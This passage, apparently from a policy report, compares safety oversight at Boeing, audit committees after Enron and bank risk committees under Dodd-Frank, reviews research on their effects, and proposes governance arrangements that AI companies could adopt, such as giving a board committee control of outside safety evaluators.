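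NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) traces the missing bolts to the factory. Workers opened the plug without the required paperwork in September 2023 to repair rivets. Somebody closed it the next day, when the specialists who were supposed to do so were not at work. Nobody inspected the work because there was no record of it.

No committee of directors could have caught this particular mistake. But the NTSB also found that Boeing's problems with removing parts were "repetitive and systemic", and that its safety management system, the company-wide process for finding and reducing risks, had been inadequate for the two years before the accident. Overseeing that system is part of the committee's job, and the committee had existed for more than four years when the accident happened.

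The FAA did not make up for the weakness. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the agency carried out more than 50 audits a year of Boeing's manufacturing but had no clear standards for what they should cover. It also threw away inspection records after five years and did not always use earlier findings to plan new inspections. Boeing had agreed to improve its safety practices in a 2015 settlement with the FAA, and was still developing the plan when it built the aircraft.

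A second review, which Congress had ordered in 2020, had started before the accident. Its panel of experts from industry and government reported to the FAA in February 2024. Koenig (2024) reported that the panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and other workers on safety, and that employees who checked aircraft on the FAA's behalf doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024). The FAA accepted all of the recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

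These findings reflect worse on the committee than the missing bolts do, because employees' fear of speaking up was one of the problems Boeing had set out to fix in 2019, and it persisted. The committee may still have achieved something, since nobody knows how Boeing would have done without it, and changing a company of that size takes years. But the detailed public diagnosis came from Congress's panel and the NTSB rather than the committee. In 2025 the NTSB recommended another independent panel to review the safety culture at Boeing's commercial aircraft business.

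OpenAI had a comparable gap in its monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. Directors can question reports closely and still miss a danger that the company never recorded.

### Audit committees and the power to hire

Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, had an audit committee chaired by Robert Jaedicke, an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. His expertise did not help much when the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, answered in practice to the managers whose accounts it checked and also sold them consulting work.

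Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed who controls the auditor. A listed company's audit committee must appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor, and settle any disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting. The auditor reports directly to the committee. Committee members cannot take consulting fees from the company or be affiliated with it. The committee must approve any other services the auditor wants to sell the company, and the auditor must tell the committee about alternative accounting treatments it has discussed with management.

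Suppose a chief financial officer wants to record a large sale this year and the auditor believes it belongs in next year's accounts. Before 2002, the executive could hint that another firm might be easier to work with. That threat now has little force because the executive cannot dismiss the auditor. The committee hears both sides and decides which accounting treatment to support. If it backs the executive, the auditor can still refuse to give a clean opinion.

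That refusal has consequences even if no one enforces it, because a listed company must file audited accounts every year or risk losing its listing. The law therefore combines a committee that controls the evaluator with a document the company needs. A federal regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, also inspects audit firms, and executives who mislead or coerce an auditor in certain ways commit a crime or civil offense.

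Research on audit committees gives limited support to the idea that independence improves results. In *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, April Klein (2002) studied abnormal accruals at large American companies in the early 1990s. These are the part of reported profit that comes from unusual accounting estimates instead of cash, and they can indicate that managers are manipulating earnings. Companies with more independent audit committees had smaller abnormal accruals. The difference was largest between committees with and without a majority of outside directors, so her results do not show that removing the last insider makes much difference.

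Roberta Romano was more skeptical in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). Most of the studies she reviewed did not find that fully independent audit committees improved companies' performance. The two findings are compatible, because a committee can make accounts more honest without making a company more profitable. The comparable test for a safety committee would be accidents prevented, which are harder to count than accruals.

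### Bank risk committees and the second reporting line

Large American banks must have a separate risk committee. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, required the Federal Reserve to mandate one, which it did in Regulation YY. The rule covers bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, with at least $50 billion in assets, a threshold set in 2018. The committee approves the company's risk policies, meets at least quarterly and documents its decisions.

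The rule requires only the committee's chair to be independent. At least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex firm. The rule's more original requirement is that each company appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive, and whose pay must not distort his or her judgment of risk.

Because the officer reports to both the chief executive and the committee, an officer who thinks a trading desk is taking too much risk can take the matter to the committee as part of the job, even if the chief executive is happy with the desk's profits. The rule also makes the officer responsible for reporting emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management, so staying silent is harder to excuse. The chief executive could still retaliate. To guard against this, 2014 guidelines from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency,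 which regulates national banks, required the board or its risk committee to approve the officer's appointment, removal and pay.

Neither OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has this kind of protection from the chief executive.

### Did stronger risk functions reduce losses?

In the best-known study, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli examined more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010, before Regulation YY. They scored each one on six features of its risk function. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether an independent director on the risk committee had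 banking experience, and whether the committee met more often than was typical. They combined the six into one index using principal component analysis.

Their main measure of risk was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk, a smaller share of bad loans, and better profits and stock returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

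Giving the risk officer more status may not be what made banks safer, because a cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid risky loans. Ellul and Yerramilli partly allowed for this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes differences that never change, such as a long tradition of prudence. But the comparison does not account for changes in attitude, such as when a new chief executive who dislikes risk arrives and promotes the risk officer in the same year. And because most of the index describes the officer, the study cannot show how much a board committee achieves by itself.

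In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had less negative stock returns and higher return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Standard governance measures such as board independence mostly had no significant effect or a negative one. Caution could again explain the result, and a bank's share price in a crisis is only a rough guide to how well it had controlled risk. Still, the study suggests that whom the risk officer reports to may matter more than how many independent directors the board has.

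Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 shows that a risk committee is not enough on its own. The bank's parent company had one, but it had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, while rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's board and managers, and also its own supervisors, who had identified weaknesses but did not force the bank to fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed.

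### What an AI company could copy

An AI company's board could adopt most of these arrangements at its next meeting.

| Feature | What the company can do alone | What a regulator adds |
|---|---|---|
| The committee controls the outside evaluator | Let the committee hire, pay and dismiss it | Standards for evaluators, and inspections of their work |
| A safety chief with two reporting lines | Require the committee's consent to appoint, pay or dismiss this person | Examiners who check that the reports are candid |
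| A protected route for complaints | Send them straight to the committee | Penalties for retaliation |
| A required opinion before release | Refuse to release a model without one | A consequence if the company releases it anyway |
| Permanence | Write the rules into the bylaws | A rule the owners cannot repeal |

Controlling the evaluator is probably the most useful of these, and it costs little. Management can choose the evaluator at OpenAI and under the accord, while Anthropic's Trust must approve outside reviewers. A committee that held the evaluator's contract could decide what the evaluator examined, read the full results before management edited them, and keep an evaluator whose findings executives disliked.

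The second reporting line costs even less, but executives might be less open with a safety chief if they knew the conversation could reach the directors. Banks accept that drawback because the Fed requires the arrangement, whereas an AI company's chief executive could persuade a sympathetic board to drop it after the first serious argument.

AI companies cannot copy the required audit opinion as easily. An auditor's refusal to give one hurts a company because the law, the stock exchange and lenders all expect audited accounts. No such party yet requires a signed safety opinion for a frontier model, and evaluators have no settled standard for giving one. A company could create part of this pressure by promising large customers, in their contracts, not to supply a model without the evaluator's opinion, though customers who wanted the model quickly might waive the promise.

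The regulators of Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank had far more power over them than any agency has over an AI company, yet they still missed problems or acted too slowly. A regulator may help a committee mainly by stopping the company from abolishing it and by giving its members a credible reason to say no. OpenAI's agreement with California does some of this, but the state lacks the permanent teams of examiners that the Fed assigns to the largest banks.
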